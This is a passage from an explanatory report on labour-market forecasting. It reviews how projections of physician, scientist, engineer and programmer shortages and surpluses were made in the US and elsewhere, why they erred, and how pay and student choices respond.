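The first three factors, multiplied together, raise the requirement by 24 percent. The fourth, which reflects an assumption that other doctors see more patients, reduces that increase to 5 percent. Without the fourth factor, the requirement would have been nearly 18 percent higher. Weiner projected a surplus of 165,000 doctors by 2000.

Weiner's result was close to GMENAC's, which seemed to confirm the earlier estimate because the methods were so different. But both methods took a relatively economical style of care as the standard and assumed the country would follow it. Weiner assumed universal insurance coverage, with 40 to 65 percent of people in managed care. Congress never passed universal coverage, and its absence should have made the surplus even larger. But many employers moved their workers to looser plans in the late 1990s,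 and patients kept seeing specialists. Richard Cooper, a physician at the Medical College of Wisconsin, told an audience of doctors that there was an "abundance" of physicians but nothing close to 165,000 too many, according to California Healthline's *PHYSICIAN SURPLUS*.

COGME used a federal requirements model and reached a similar conclusion about specialists. Its 2000 update projected 115,000 too many specialists and 35,000 too few generalists if current patterns persisted. At the end of the decade, official advisers still thought the country was training too many doctors.

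### Income growth and the turn to shortage

Cooper had doubted the surplus since 1995, when he projected only a modest one that would disappear after 2010. He argued that economic growth determines how much medical care people buy, especially specialist care. Earlier demand models had left out economic growth. When HRSA projected a surplus of 70,000 doctors for 2000, it explicitly assumed no major changes in prices or incomes.

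A forecast of this kind depends largely on its assumption about economic growth. Suppose the use of doctors per person rises 0.7 percent for each 1 percent rise in income per person. If income per person grows 2 percent a year, demand per person rises 32 percent in twenty years. If it grows 1 percent a year, demand per person rises 15 percent. On a workforce of 800,000, the difference is about 137,000 doctors.

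In 2002 Cooper and his colleagues projected a growing shortage that could reach 200,000 doctors by about 2020. COGME soon changed its position as well. In the 2004 projections for the council, the number of full-time-equivalent doctors grew 24 percent between 2000 and 2020, to 972,000, and the number per person grew 5 percent. A shortage of 85,000 despite that growth implies that the country would need about 324 doctors per 100,000 people, 15 percent more than it had in 2000.

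Cooper was right that demand per person would keep rising, and his method did better than the other two on the direction of change but much worse on its size. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) estimates that the country was short 37,100 doctors in 2021, less than a fifth of Cooper's figure. His warning may explain some of the difference, since medical schools expanded after 2002. But the link between income and medical care doesn't determine who provides the care. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants have taken on a growing share of it, so a forecaster who assumes doctors will provide all of the added care will overestimate how many are needed.

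### The freeze on residency places

The surplus forecasts had some influence on policy, though less at first than forecasters wanted. GMENAC recommended a 10 percent cut in medical school enrollment. Six years later its report was still the standard work for policymakers, according to the introduction to an essay by Tarlov, the committee's chairman. The government never imposed the cut, but enrollment in conventional (allopathic) medical schools stopped growing and stayed at about 66,000 from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s.

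The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 imposed the lasting restriction. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, pays much of hospitals' cost of training residents. The act limited the number of residents Medicare would pay for at each existing teaching hospital to roughly the number there in 1996. Congress has since added 1,200 places, but the limit otherwise still applies.

The forecasts probably contributed to the funding limit. In the years before the act, COGME had recommended limiting first-year residencies to 110 percent of the number of US medical graduates. The Institute of Medicine had advised against opening any new medical schools, and most national medical organizations, including the AAMC, had called for slower growth. Teaching hospitals would normally have fought a limit on their funding, but they could not easily object while their own association was warning of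 a surplus.

But the act was meant to reduce the deficit, and Medicare's payments for residents had no upper limit, so Congress had a reason to cap them regardless of the forecasts. It had also declined to act on a forecast of nearly the same size in 1980. The forecasts probably made the freeze easier to pass without being the main reason for it.

People also tend to overstate what the freeze did. It limited Medicare's payments, but hospitals could still add residents at their own expense. The number of doctors finishing residency rose from about 27,000 a year in the AAMC's 2010 projections to 29,000 in its 2015 projections. Extra residency places also take a long time to affect the supply of doctors. When the AAMC's 2015 model included a proposal to add 3,000 Medicare-funded places a year from 2017 to 2021, the projected supply in 2025 rose by only 14,900 doctors, or 1.8 percent. The effect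 of a freeze would be larger over several decades.

### The AAMC's projected shortages

In 2010 the AAMC published a single figure, a shortage of 130,600 doctors by 2025. Since 2015 it has published ranges, which consultants prepare using microsimulation.

| AAMC edition | Target year | Projected shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2025 | 46,100–90,400 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 61,700–94,700 |
| 2017 | 2030 | 40,800–104,900 |
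| 2018 | 2030 | 42,600–121,300 |
| 2019 | 2032 | 46,900–121,900 |
| 2020 | 2033 | 54,100–139,000 |
| 2021 | 2034 | 37,800–124,000 |
| 2024 | 2036 | 13,500–86,000 |

These ranges show how results vary across scenarios and are not margins of error. *The Complexities of Physician Supply and Demand* (AAMC, 2015) combines four supply scenarios, such as doctors retiring two years earlier, with six demand scenarios, such as wider use of nurse practitioners. The 24 combinations gave shortages from about 3,200 to 110,500, and the published range covers roughly the middle half of those results. Each combination counts equally, however likely it is, so the range can change when the modelers add or drop a scenario, even if nothing has changed in medicine.

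This happened in 2024, when the top of the projected shortage range fell from 124,000 to 86,000. The AAMC's *The Complexities of Physician Supply and Demand* (2024) attributes the drop to new scenarios in which residency places grow 1 percent a year, and warns that without more funding the shortage would be close to its 2021 projection. The AAMC represents the medical schools and teaching hospitals that would receive this funding, so a reader should check how much of the projected shortage depends on it. The 2024 edition also lowered the projected population for 2034 by 6.6 million. At the rate the AAMC used in 2015, when 10.2 million fewer people meant 24,000 fewer doctors, the smaller population alone would cut demand by about 15,500 doctors.

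The assumption about nurse practitioners matters even more. The 2015 edition projected that by 2025 there would be 114,900 more advanced-practice nurses than the health system would need at existing staffing levels. In the most ambitious scenario, each extra nurse practitioner in primary care replaces half a doctor, and each one in surgery replaces a fifth of one. This cuts the demand for doctors by 41,800, nearly as much as the low end of the projected shortage. The AAMC acknowledged that it had little evidence for these fractions. It left out a similar adjustment for physician assistants because it lacked the data.

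HRSA projected a shortage of 187,130 doctors by 2037 and, in its next edition, 141,160 by 2038. Both figures exceed the top of the AAMC's range for 2036. One likely reason is that HRSA's main scenario keeps the number of new doctors at recent levels, while several of the AAMC's scenarios let it grow. HRSA's projection fell by about 46,000 between two editions of the same model, which is about the size of the AAMC's low-end shortage projection from 2015.

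### How the projections for 2025 have turned out

The target year of the 2015 and 2016 editions has passed, but the most recent comparable count, in the AAMC's 2024 edition, is for 2021, so any judgment of their accuracy is provisional. This table compares that count with the main scenario of the 2015 edition, in FTE doctors.

| Specialty group | Actual 2013 | Projected for 2025 | Actual 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
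| Primary care, including hospitalists | 240,800 | 266,700 | 274,200 |
| Medical specialties | 125,600 | 142,500 | 151,000 |
| Surgical specialties | 155,300 | 155,100 | 156,500 |
| Other specialties | 245,500 | 269,600 | 272,300 |
| Total | 767,200 | 833,900 | 854,000 |

The 2015 edition projected 808,900 doctors for 2021, which was 5 percent too low, and even its most optimistic scenario fell short. By 2021, every group had passed its 2025 projection. The 2021 projection was nearly exact for surgeons, and its largest percentage error was in medical specialties such as cardiology. The 2024 edition separately lists hospitalists (doctors who care only for hospital patients) who trained in primary care.

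An error of 5 percent is as small as the error in the old supply projections for 2000, but here it amounts to 45,000 doctors, about the size of the smallest shortage the AAMC projected. Some of the error may come from the unit of measurement. The 2015 edition defined a full-time equivalent (FTE) as the average hours of a doctor in the same specialty, so if doctors now work shorter hours and the AAMC has updated the average, the FTE count rises even though doctors provide no more care.

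If supply grew after 2021 at the pace the 2015 edition expected, it reached about 879,000 doctors in 2025. The same edition projected demand of 865,000 to 911,400, so the result would be anywhere from a surplus of 14,000 to a shortage of 32,000, which is below the published shortage range. Demand was probably also lower than projected, because the population was about 332 million in 2021, roughly 5 million below the path the AAMC had assumed. By the AAMC's own conversion, that lowers demand by 12,000 doctors.

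The AAMC's direct estimate of the 2021 shortage, 37,100 doctors, is higher than this calculation suggests. A straight line from the 2015 edition's starting shortage of 11,000 to its range for 2025 gives 34,000 to 64,000 for 2021, so the estimate is just inside the low end. But the AAMC thinks COVID-19 raised demand by about 1 percent, or nearly 9,000 doctors, and without that the shortage would be below the range. The 2016 edition did worse. *Physician Supply and Demand Through 2025* (AAMC, 2016) projected a shortage of at least 61,700 in 2025 and stated that the shortage would persist under every likely scenario. A year later, *The Complexities of Physician Supply and Demand* (Dall, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2017) lowered the 2025 range to between 34,600 and 88,000.

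None of this measures demand independently. As HRSA did in its 2014 nursing projections, the AAMC assumes that supply equals demand in the starting year, except where it has an estimate of an existing shortage. If hospitals hire 20,000 more doctors than projected, the next edition counts them all as demand and projects the shortage from that higher starting point.

In a separate review, the AAMC scored ten projections of the number of doctors in 2020, including its own. The estimated supply fell outside the projected range in half of them, even though seven of the ten came out in 2015 or later and so looked only a few years ahead. The older ones were further off. The review didn't score any projection of demand or of a shortage.

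### Is the shortage general or local?

Edward Salsberg had been responsible for physician projections at the AAMC and HRSA. In July 2015, four months after the AAMC released new projections, he published an article rejecting the idea of a national shortage. "I no longer believe the nation is facing a general physician shortage," he said, as quoted in *Are we on the cusp of A physician shortage* (Grebenstein, 2015). He gave three reasons, all of which had developed faster than he expected: the growth in nurse practitioners, physician assistants and other professions, the redesign of care around teams, and new technology. He still saw shortages in particular communities and specialties, but he thought these called for a different policy. He supported redirecting the $10 billion a year that the federal government spent on residencies instead of increasing it.

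The AAMC's own figures partly support him. Between 2013 and 2021 the number of FTE doctors rose 11 percent, while the population grew about 5 percent. Yet the number of additional primary care doctors needed to remove every federal shortage-area designation rose from 8,200 to 15,200. The designations measure need rather than demand, but the increase suggests that many of the new doctors went to other areas or other specialties. More residency positions wouldn't necessarily fix that.

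Unequal access to doctors can leave a large unmet need. The AAMC calculated in 2024 that if people without insurance and people outside the suburbs used as much care as insured people in the suburbs, the country would have been short 117,100 doctors in 2021. If everyone used as much care as insured white suburban residents, the shortage would have been 202,800. The AAMC leaves these figures out of its projected shortage ranges because they measure need rather than demand.

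The AAMC accepts many criticisms of its projections and argues that they are reasons to improve the models. In its review, it points out that most models cover one profession at a time, provide little information about where doctors will practice, and rely on poor data on hours and retirement. It recommends projecting the services patients will use and then working out which professions could provide them. It also argues that critics often attack a projection because they dislike the policy tied to it.

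That is a reasonable case for continuing to project supply, since someone has to decide on the number of training places today, but a weaker case for publishing a national shortage as the headline. Green and colleagues had already advised forecasters in 2004 to avoid claiming a shortage or surplus even moderately far ahead, and urged family doctors not to overreact to "the workforce study of the day." A planner can follow this advice and still use supply projections to estimate how many more doctors a change in policy would produce, because that doesn't require an estimate of how many are needed.

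### Anesthesiologists in Israel

Very few researchers check the requirements they projected for a single specialty. In *Pitfalls encountered while projecting the future Israeli anesthesiologist workforce*, Wimpfheimer, Ginosar and colleagues (2026) checked their own forecasts, which were based on a 2005 survey of 30 hospital departments. Those departments employed 711 anesthesiologists in 2005 and 1,227 in 2021.

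| Method used in 2005 | Additional anesthesiologists projected | Actual increase | Error in the 2021 total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant number per person | 195–269 | 516 | −26 to −20 |
| Number of operations | 267–281 | 516 | −20 to −19 |

The researchers counted a forecast as accurate if it came within 20 percent of the actual total, so the highest of these barely passes. But that total includes the 711 people already at work, which makes the forecasts look better than they were. They predicted only 38 to 54 percent of the increase.

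The researchers call the first method "needs-based," although it just keeps the 2005 ratio of 10.8 anesthesiologists per 100,000 people. Israel's population grew faster than they had expected, but rerunning the calculation with the actual population raised the projected increase only to between 261 and 281, still about half the actual increase. Most of the error came from the ratio, which had reached 13.2 by 2021, partly because the population had aged and births had increased. The ratio was also too low even for 2005, when most department heads were already reporting shortages.

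The second method divided the expected number of operations by the 879 anesthetics that each anesthesiologist gave in a year. Later data showed 8.6 percent more operations than forecast, which would raise the projected increase from 267 to about 350. A 2011 union contract also gave anesthesiologists two more weeks of vacation, which reduced their availability by 4 to 5 percent and would bring the increase to about 400. The rest of the forecast error probably reflects work the forecast left out, such as anesthetics for heart procedures and scans outside the operating room, and the expansion of private hospitals. After a 2018 reform allowed private hospitals to provide publicly funded procedures, they hired more of their own anesthesiologists instead of relying on public hospital staff working extra shifts.

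Of 34 department heads, 21 reported in 2021 that their hospitals routinely closed operating rooms or canceled procedures for lack of staff. Department heads have an interest in reporting shortages, but if they were right, demand exceeded the 1,227 anesthesiologists employed, and the 2005 forecasts missed it by more than the table shows.

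## Check how wages and students respond: engineer and scientist forecasts

In the late 1980s, analysts at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much of the country's basic research, calculated that the United States would produce 675,000 too few scientists and engineers by 2006. Unlike the physician forecasters, they didn't try to estimate demand. They also left out pay, even though changes in pay usually close much of the gap between supply and demand. Congress still put the number in a law, and many people who entered graduate school in those years expecting plenty of jobs didn't find them.

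### How NSF arrived at 675,000

The analysts, who worked in NSF's policy research division under Peter House, started in 1984 at the request of the White House science office, according to *NSF Review* (Wells, 1992), testimony to Congress by an official of its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage* (Mervis, 1991) reported instead that NSF's director, Erich Bloch, asked for the work in 1985 while trying to get the agency's budget doubled. Both accounts may be true, since Bloch told GAO he was heavily involved in the study.

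House started from the fact that the number of college-age Americans had peaked in the early 1980s and would fall through most of the 1990s. He assumed that a constant share of them, between 4 and 5 percent, would earn degrees in natural science or engineering. As a stand-in for future demand he used the number of such degrees in 1984–86, which was a record. The calculation was roughly:

Shortfall = sum over years of (yearly degrees in 1984–86 − number of 22-year-olds × constant share who earn such a degree)

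Suppose there are 4 million 22-year-olds and 5 percent of them earn a science or engineering degree, which makes 200,000 degrees a year. If the number of 22-year-olds falls to 3.4 million and the share stays at 5 percent, there will be 170,000 degrees a year. With a benchmark of 200,000, the shortfall is 30,000 a year, or 600,000 over twenty years. With a benchmark of 180,000, the twenty-year shortfall would be only 200,000. If the share rose to 5.9 percent, there would be no shortfall.

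NSF first published the results in April 1987 as *The Science and Engineering Pipeline*, which projected a shortfall of 692,000 bachelor's degrees between 1985 and 2010. Later drafts projected 675,000 by 2006. Wells explained that NSF used "shortfall" for the difference between a historical or expected value and an actual or adjusted one, so a fall from a record year counts as a shortfall even if employers want fewer graduates. House told an advisory panel in January 1991 that his staff had refused to estimate demand separately because they thought the numbers were too weak. That was a sensible reason not to estimate demand, but NSF should then also have avoided the word "shortfall," which most people read as a shortage.

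House defended the constant share by pointing out that it had barely moved in thirty years, according to Mervis's *Analysts Debunk Idea Of Scientist Shortage, Citing Defects In Current Economic Models*. But graduates don't always work in the field they studied. The National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) cites evidence that 53.5 percent of computer science bachelor's graduates took jobs outside the field, and that only a third of people in computer science jobs had a degree in it. So employers couldn't rely on even an accurate forecast of degrees to know how many people could do the work.

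### How the number spread

The figure changed as people passed it on. The American Association of Engineering Societies traced one newspaper story back to its source in 1990, and Marr, in *Supplement to Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s*, reproduces the chain:

| Where the claim appeared | Number | What was missing | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF working drafts, from 1988 | 540,000 and 675,000 | People with bachelor's degrees | 2000 and 2006 |
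| Congressional task force, 1988 | Up to 560,000 | Science and engineering professionals | 2010 |
| *Chronicle of Higher Education*, 1989 | 560,000 | Scientists and engineers | 2000 |
| Women's College Coalition press release, 1989 | About 750,000 | Scientists and engineers | 2000 |
| Frederick, Maryland, newspaper, 1990 | 750,000 | Scientists and engineers | 2000 |

In two years, the projection had changed from a drop in degrees to a shortage of working professionals, with a different number and deadline. A 1990 federal law on science education also cited the 675,000 figure as a reason to spend more, but moved the date of the shortage forward to 2000.

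NSF's chief lobbyist, Raymond Bye, told Mervis that he didn't think the agency had ever cited a particular number in testimony. But Bloch had come close. The text of his oral statement to a Senate committee in March 1986 says the country would produce nearly 700,000 fewer graduates in these fields over the next twenty years. House and his deputy, Roger Shull, were more open, writing in a book on policy analysis that the shortfall argument had helped justify President Reagan's proposal to double NSF's budget.

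Notes inside NSF show that some staff saw the problem early. On a 1985 draft that predicted larger shortages of people with doctorates, someone wrote that a shortage depends on demand as well as supply. On a 1988 memo from House to NSF's deputy director, someone wrote by hand that there was no point in trying to raise salaries and that the agency should focus on preparing students better. The writer of that comment considered pay, but treated it as a policy NSF might pursue, whereas employers who can't fill positions tend to raise pay without government encouragement.

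### The 1992 hearing

Representative Howard Wolpe, who chaired the oversight subcommittee of the House science committee, asked NSF for its files in August 1991 and held a hearing on April 8, 1992. According to West (1992), in *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed*, witnesses called the study "seriously flawed" and testified that the shortage, which should have started in the late 1980s, had never appeared. Many fields had a surplus. (The website of *Education Week*, which published the article, dates it to 1994, but it ran in the issue of April 15, 1992.)

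GAO looked into who had reviewed the study. NSF had given the subcommittee a list of nine reviewers, seven of them from outside the agency. Eight told GAO they hadn't given NSF formal comments, and the ninth couldn't remember. NSF officials then explained that by "review" they had meant "professional interaction," which included informal discussions of related topics. NSF had also claimed that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the work, but that office denied it. GAO did find that the study had gone through NSF's normal internal approvals. It went out to more than 2,000 people with a disclaimer that it wasn't official policy.

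The strongest criticism from inside NSF came from its statistics division. *Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s* (Marr 2010) lists critiques of House's 1989 draft by two of the division's staff, one on the bachelor's degree projections and one on the doctorate projections. The disagreement became serious enough that a business school dean reviewed it.

House testified that he had meant to describe a hypothetical situation, not to forecast supply and demand. Forecasters often defend projections this way, but the defense is weaker than usual here because House had boasted in his book of how widely people accepted the result. Walter Massey, who replaced Bloch as director, said that others had used the figure "well beyond its limited utility."

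The hearing didn't test whether the projected fall in degrees was right. Even if the number of graduates had fallen by as much as House calculated, the shortage forecast would still have been wrong, because employers didn't want to hire at the 1984–86 rate.

### The job market of the 1990s

According to the National Research Council, NSF's models missed several events. A recession cut state and federal budgets for education and research. The Cold War ended, and defense spending fell. Congress abolished mandatory retirement, so professors hired in the 1960s stayed in their posts longer. House can't fairly be blamed for not predicting in 1987 that the Cold War would end. But the council adds that the models also left out labor market adjustments such as changes in pay, immigration and moves between fields. It thinks regularly updated models that included these adjustments would have given earlier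 warning and had smaller errors.

Policymakers were surprised by how many new PhDs graduated without a job and by the rapid growth in temporary postdoctoral research jobs, especially in biology. The *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group on the Supply of Science* (1993), prepared by federal agencies, described the market for new scientists and engineers as weak, but noted that their unemployment rate was well below the national average and similar to that of other professionals. The group thought it would probably never be possible to predict shortages accurately several years ahead.

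Most members of the group expected the weakness to pass, and in computing it did. By the late 1990s, companies were competing hard for programmers as personal computers spread, old software needed fixing before the year 2000, and investors put large sums into internet startups. In 1995, two other researchers had built a detailed model that forecast a considerable oversupply in most science and engineering fields. It also left out wages. So forecasters who ignored pay predicted a shortage just before a weak market and, at least in computing, a surplus just before a strong one.

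### Relative pay as a test

Thirty years before the pipeline study, economists had already argued about a supposed shortage of engineers, and they had used pay to settle it. David Blank and George Stigler defined a shortage as a situation in which the number of workers available grows more slowly than the number employers want at recent salaries. Their test was whether pay in the occupation was rising faster than pay elsewhere:

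Relative pay = average pay in the occupation ÷ average pay in comparable occupations

If engineers' pay rises from $60,000 to $66,000 while comparable workers' pay rises from $50,000 to $57,500, engineers' pay falls from 1.20 to about 1.15 times that of comparable workers. Engineers are earning more, but there is no sign of a shortage. Blank and Stigler (1957) reported that engineers' relative income had generally fallen over the previous twenty-five years, even though their numbers had grown very fast, and concluded that there had been no shortage up to at least 1955.

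Critics accepted the long-run trend but thought it irrelevant, since employers had only been complaining of shortages since the Korean War. Hugh Folk, an economist who updated the comparison for NASA, found that the trend had reversed at about that time. In *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers* (1968), he concluded that there was a shortage of engineers by this definition from 1953 into the 1960s, and that Blank and Stigler "simply published too soon." Engineers' pay rose relative to that of all wage earners and of manufacturing workers, but Folk couldn't show that it rose relative to that of other professionals.

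Folk also found that aeronautical and electrical engineers were persistently scarce, while chemical, civil, mining and industrial engineers were plentiful. This is the best reason not to dismiss every claim of a shortage. In 1993 the federal group noted that some fields can have shortages while others have surpluses. Anyone testing a claim should therefore compare pay in the particular field over the last few years, not the last few decades.

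The test fails where pay can't rise. In the 1950s, high schools that paid all teachers on a single scale couldn't offer more to mathematics teachers, who could earn more in industry. Pay stayed flat, and untrained teachers taught many mathematics classes. Folk called this a controlled-price shortage and thought government agencies had the same problem.

### How a shortage can last while pay rises

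Kenneth Arrow and William Capron explained in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (1959) why rising pay, the textbook remedy for a shortage, might not end one for years. Employers don't raise pay as soon as they have a vacancy, because they are unsure what the right salary is and a raise for new hires can force them to raise everyone else's pay. If demand keeps growing in the meantime, the salary that would fill every post keeps rising too, and actual pay never catches up. Arrow and Capron called this a dynamic shortage.

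Suppose that, at any given salary, employers want 1,000 more engineers each year than the year before. Each 1 percent rise in pay reduces the number they want by 100 and brings in 100 more engineers, so it closes the gap by 200. Pay therefore has to rise 5 percent a year to keep the gap from growing. Suppose also that employers respond slowly, raising pay by 1 percent a year for every 500 vacancies. The shortage then grows until it reaches 2,500 vacancies, when pay is rising 5 percent a year, and stays there as long as demand keeps rising at the same rate. If employers responded twice as fast, the shortage would level off at 1,250.

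*Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958) gives the math for many connected markets at once, such as those for physicists and electrical engineers. When demand rises steadily, the shortage in each market grows toward a fixed limit. In the long run, how fast pay rises depends only on supply and demand, but the number of posts left empty depends on how quickly employers react.

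Employers who complain about a dynamic shortage have a real problem, but the shortage has a limit and ends soon after demand stops growing. Most projected gaps keep widening until the target year because the forecaster has held pay constant. In 1963, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) assumed that recent trends in research and development would continue and projected a shortage of 267,000 engineers by 1970. Folk doubted that so many vacancies could build up, because even a few would make employers offer higher pay.

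Employers also get by with fewer people. In the early postwar years, companies commonly had new graduate engineers spend a year or two on basic drafting. As engineers became expensive, companies largely stopped. Between 1950 and 1960 the share of engineers and chemists among employees fell in several industries, for instance from 6.6 to 5.6 percent in petroleum refining. Some of that decline would probably have happened anyway as the industries matured.

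### How students overshoot

Higher salaries can also draw in too many students. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush's science adviser, Allan Bromley, worried that clever students would head for the fields with projected shortages and cause dangerous swings in supply. The economist Richard Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* had already described such swings. In a cobweb model, students choose a field based on today's pay but graduate about four years later, when conditions may have changed.

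Suppose employers hire 50,000 new engineers a year at a starting salary of $70,000, and 1,000 fewer for each $1,000 added to the salary. Then a boom makes them want to hire 10,000 more at any given salary. Only 50,000 engineers graduate that year, so the starting salary rises to $80,000. In response, 800 more students enroll in engineering for every $1,000 that the salary is above $70,000.

| Year | Graduates | Starting salary | Graduates four years later |
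|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | $80,000 | 58,000 |
| 4 | 58,000 | $72,000 | 51,600 |
| 8 | 51,600 | $78,400 | 56,700 |
| 12 | 56,700 | $73,300 | 52,600 |

The swings get smaller each time, and the salary would eventually settle at about $75,600. If students responded more strongly to pay than employers did, the swings would grow.

A forecaster who holds pay constant will get both the start and the end of this cycle wrong. In year 0, employers want 60,000 engineers at the old salary of $70,000 and only 50,000 are available, so the forecaster projects a shortage of 10,000 a year. Four years later, employers want 50,000 at the current salary of $80,000 and 58,000 are graduating, which looks like a surplus.

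The swing is worse if the boom is short. If demand has returned to its original level by year 4, the 58,000 graduates will push the starting salary down to $62,000. That is $8,000 less than before the boom and $18,000 less than the salary that attracted them.

There is good evidence that students respond to pay, though it isn't uniform. Blank and Stigler compared only four branches of engineering, over three periods between 1929 and 1948. In two of those periods, the branches where pay had risen most also had the largest growth in their share of degrees about two years later. But Folk found that rising pay in the 1950s brought no rush into engineering as a whole. In 1964 only 10.4 percent of men starting college chose it, a smaller share than in earlier years, although the share of degrees in mathematics did rise.

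Later work suggests that students look further ahead than the cobweb model assumes. *The Engineering Labor Market* (Ryoo and Rosen, 2004) found that enrollment is very sensitive to career prospects in engineering, and that a model in which students partly anticipate future demand fits the US data reasonably well. An earlier version of the model, described in the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, predicts that fewer students will enter engineering when many are already studying it, because they expect to compete with a large graduating class. This should make the swings milder than in the example above.

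That finding may not hold for doctorates. Participants in the same National Academies workshop noted that a PhD takes much longer, that research grants create jobs for graduate students whether or not there will be jobs for them later, and that students may overrate their own chances. Immigration, by contrast, speeds up adjustment. Since Congress expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, employers have been able to change the number of engineers within about a year. According to the National Academies, this makes the cycles faster and the changes in pay smaller.

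### Later claims of a general shortage

Claims of a shortage returned in the 2000s, now usually about "STEM" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The National Science Board, which oversees NSF, warned of an "emerging and critical problem" in the science and engineering workforce, according to Agres's *US faces science shortage*.

The sociologist Hal Salzman estimated in *What Shortages* (Issues in Science and Technology) that US colleges produced about 500,000 STEM graduates a year for roughly 180,000 openings in STEM jobs. Even with a much broader definition of a STEM job, there were 50 to 70 percent more graduates than openings. The information technology industry, which complained most about shortages, hired only about two thirds of each year's new computer science graduates.

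Some graduates who work in other fields never wanted a technical job, and others got a better offer, so not all of them are surplus. Lowell compared students who began college with similar interests and found that the ones who left STEM went into fields that paid more. That makes the "surplus" look less like unemployment, but it also counts against a shortage, because employers desperate for these people could have outbid the other fields. The demographer Michael Teitelbaum reached a similar conclusion in a 2014 book, which counted five cycles since the Second World War in which alarm about a shortage led to a boom in funding and training, then a bust for the people who had trained.

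In 2011, President Obama's Jobs and Competitiveness Council said that the country needed to train 10,000 more engineers a year. But the president's science advisers calculated that it was already graduating about 25,000 more engineers a year than found work in engineering. Salzman adds that pay was flattening in all but a few fields.

At about the same time, Steve Jobs told Obama that Apple would have put 700,000 manufacturing jobs in the United States if it could have found enough engineers. Salzman estimated that paying American wages would have cost Apple another $26 billion a year, slightly more than its profit in 2011. The estimate is rough and leaves out advantages such as being close to suppliers, but it shows that a lack of engineers was probably not the main obstacle.

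A narrow field can still have a shortage. Salzman himself describes steeply rising salaries in computing in the late 1990s, which meet the relative-pay test, though that boom was over by 2002.

### Who commissions shortage studies

One of the National Research Council's requirements for a good forecast is that whoever makes it should have no stake in how people respond. Few of the shortage forecasts discussed so far meet this requirement. NSF wanted a larger budget. The National Education Association represented teachers, who benefit when schools compete for them. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) represents the hospitals that would receive money for residents, and technology companies that report shortages often want more visas for foreign workers. The Science Coalition promotes federal funding of university research, and its *Fueling America's Workforce Pipeline* (2025)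 argues that cuts to federal research funding would make it harder for employers to fill jobs.

Salzman thinks the technology industry's talk of scarce talent was partly a cover for offshoring. Companies had justified moving work offshore by the savings, but he argues that they began to say they were searching for talent after legislators in 40 states introduced more than 200 bills to restrict offshoring in 2004. The timing doesn't quite fit, since he also traces the complaints to the hiring panic of the internet boom, when salaries really were rising.

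When organizations with a stake in the result projected shortages, they tended to overestimate them. The pipeline study, the teachers' union's 1987 warning and the AAMC's 2016 projection all seem to have been too high. But these are only three cases, and the first two are well known because they were so wrong. Forecasters with less to gain have also been badly wrong in both directions, as with the federal projections for doctors and nurses. The AAMC itself warned of too many doctors in the 1990s.

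Critics of shortage claims can also have an interest in the outcome, because people already in an occupation gain when fewer others enter it. One witness against the pipeline study in 1992 was Kevin Aylesworth, a physicist who had founded a network of young scientists struggling to find permanent jobs.

A forecast deserves more scrutiny when the forecaster has a stake in it, and pay is a good place to start because the forecaster usually doesn't control it. It also helps to see whether the forecast leaves out a comparison. In 2019, the American Institute of Physics reported a warning, made at a congressional hearing, that about half of US industry workers with science degrees would be eligible to retire within a decade. If careers last 40 years and workers are spread evenly by age, about a quarter become eligible in any decade. Half would be unusually high, but only twice that rate, and many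 people keep working after they become eligible. The claim can be checked in 2029 if someone counts how many workers actually left.

### A million missing programmers

The best-known recent shortage forecast whose target date has passed is about computing. In 2013 the education nonprofit Code.org popularized the claim that by 2020 the country would have a million more computing jobs than computer science students. The million was the difference between 1.4 million job openings projected over the decade and 400,000 graduates.

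This repeats the teachers' union's mistake of counting all the openings but only one source of people to fill them. If only a third of computing jobs go to people with computer science degrees, as the National Research Council reported in 2000, filling those openings would take about 470,000 graduates. The gap would be about 70,000 if every graduate took a computing job, or about 280,000 if 53.5 percent of them went elsewhere.

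Students also responded as models that include pay would predict. The 400,000 figure was based on the assumption that colleges would keep awarding about 40,000 computer science degrees a year, roughly the 2010 number. They awarded about 97,000 in 2020 and about 113,000 in 2023, according to the National Center for Education Statistics, and more than 600,000 over the decade to 2020. Employers did compete hard for programmers for much of that time, so the claim was right that demand was strong but wrong to treat supply as fixed.

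Many people who enrolled in 2021, when technology companies were hiring rapidly, graduated in 2025, after large layoffs at those companies. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported in 2025 that unemployment among recent graduates was 6.1 percent in computer science and 7.5 percent in computer engineering, compared with 5.8 percent for all recent graduates. That looks like the second row of the cobweb table, but it isn't a collapse. Only about 17 percent of employed graduates in these two majors had jobs that don't usually require a degree, compared with about 41 percent of all recent graduates, and typical starting pay in the two majors was among the highest of any major. The data are from 2023, before AI tools could have had most of their effect on junior programmers, which a later section covers.

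## How to plan when the projection will be wrong

Governments and colleges have to decide how many people to train this year even though they know the projection they are using will be wrong. They can't remove the error, but they can often use a projection that covers fewer years, and they can avoid commitments that are hard to reverse.

### How the error grows with the horizon

*Physician supply forecast* (Roberfroid, Leonard and Stordeur, 2009) compares six projections of the number of doctors with later counts. It doesn't calculate all the errors the same way, so the table restates them as percentages of the actual number. The paper also gives two versions of the 1994 French count, with two digits swapped, and the table uses only one.

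| Projection | Target year | Years ahead | Projected | Actual | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, from 1982 | 1988 | 6 | 180,691 | 164,667 | +9.7 |
| France, from 1985 | 1994 | 9 | 193,160 | 184,516 | +4.7 |
| France, from 1988 | 1997 | 9 | 197,406 | 189,802 | +4.0 |
| France, from 1992 | 1994 | 2 | 185,260 | 184,516 | +0.4 |
| France, from 1992 | 1999 | 7 | 192,779 | 196,968 | −2.1 |
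| France, from 1992 | 2004 | 12 | 195,714 | 211,425 | −7.4 |
| Australia, from 2001 | 2003 | 2 | 54,294 | 56,207 | −3.4 |
| Australia, from 2001 | 2004 | 3 | 55,000 | 59,004 | −6.8 |
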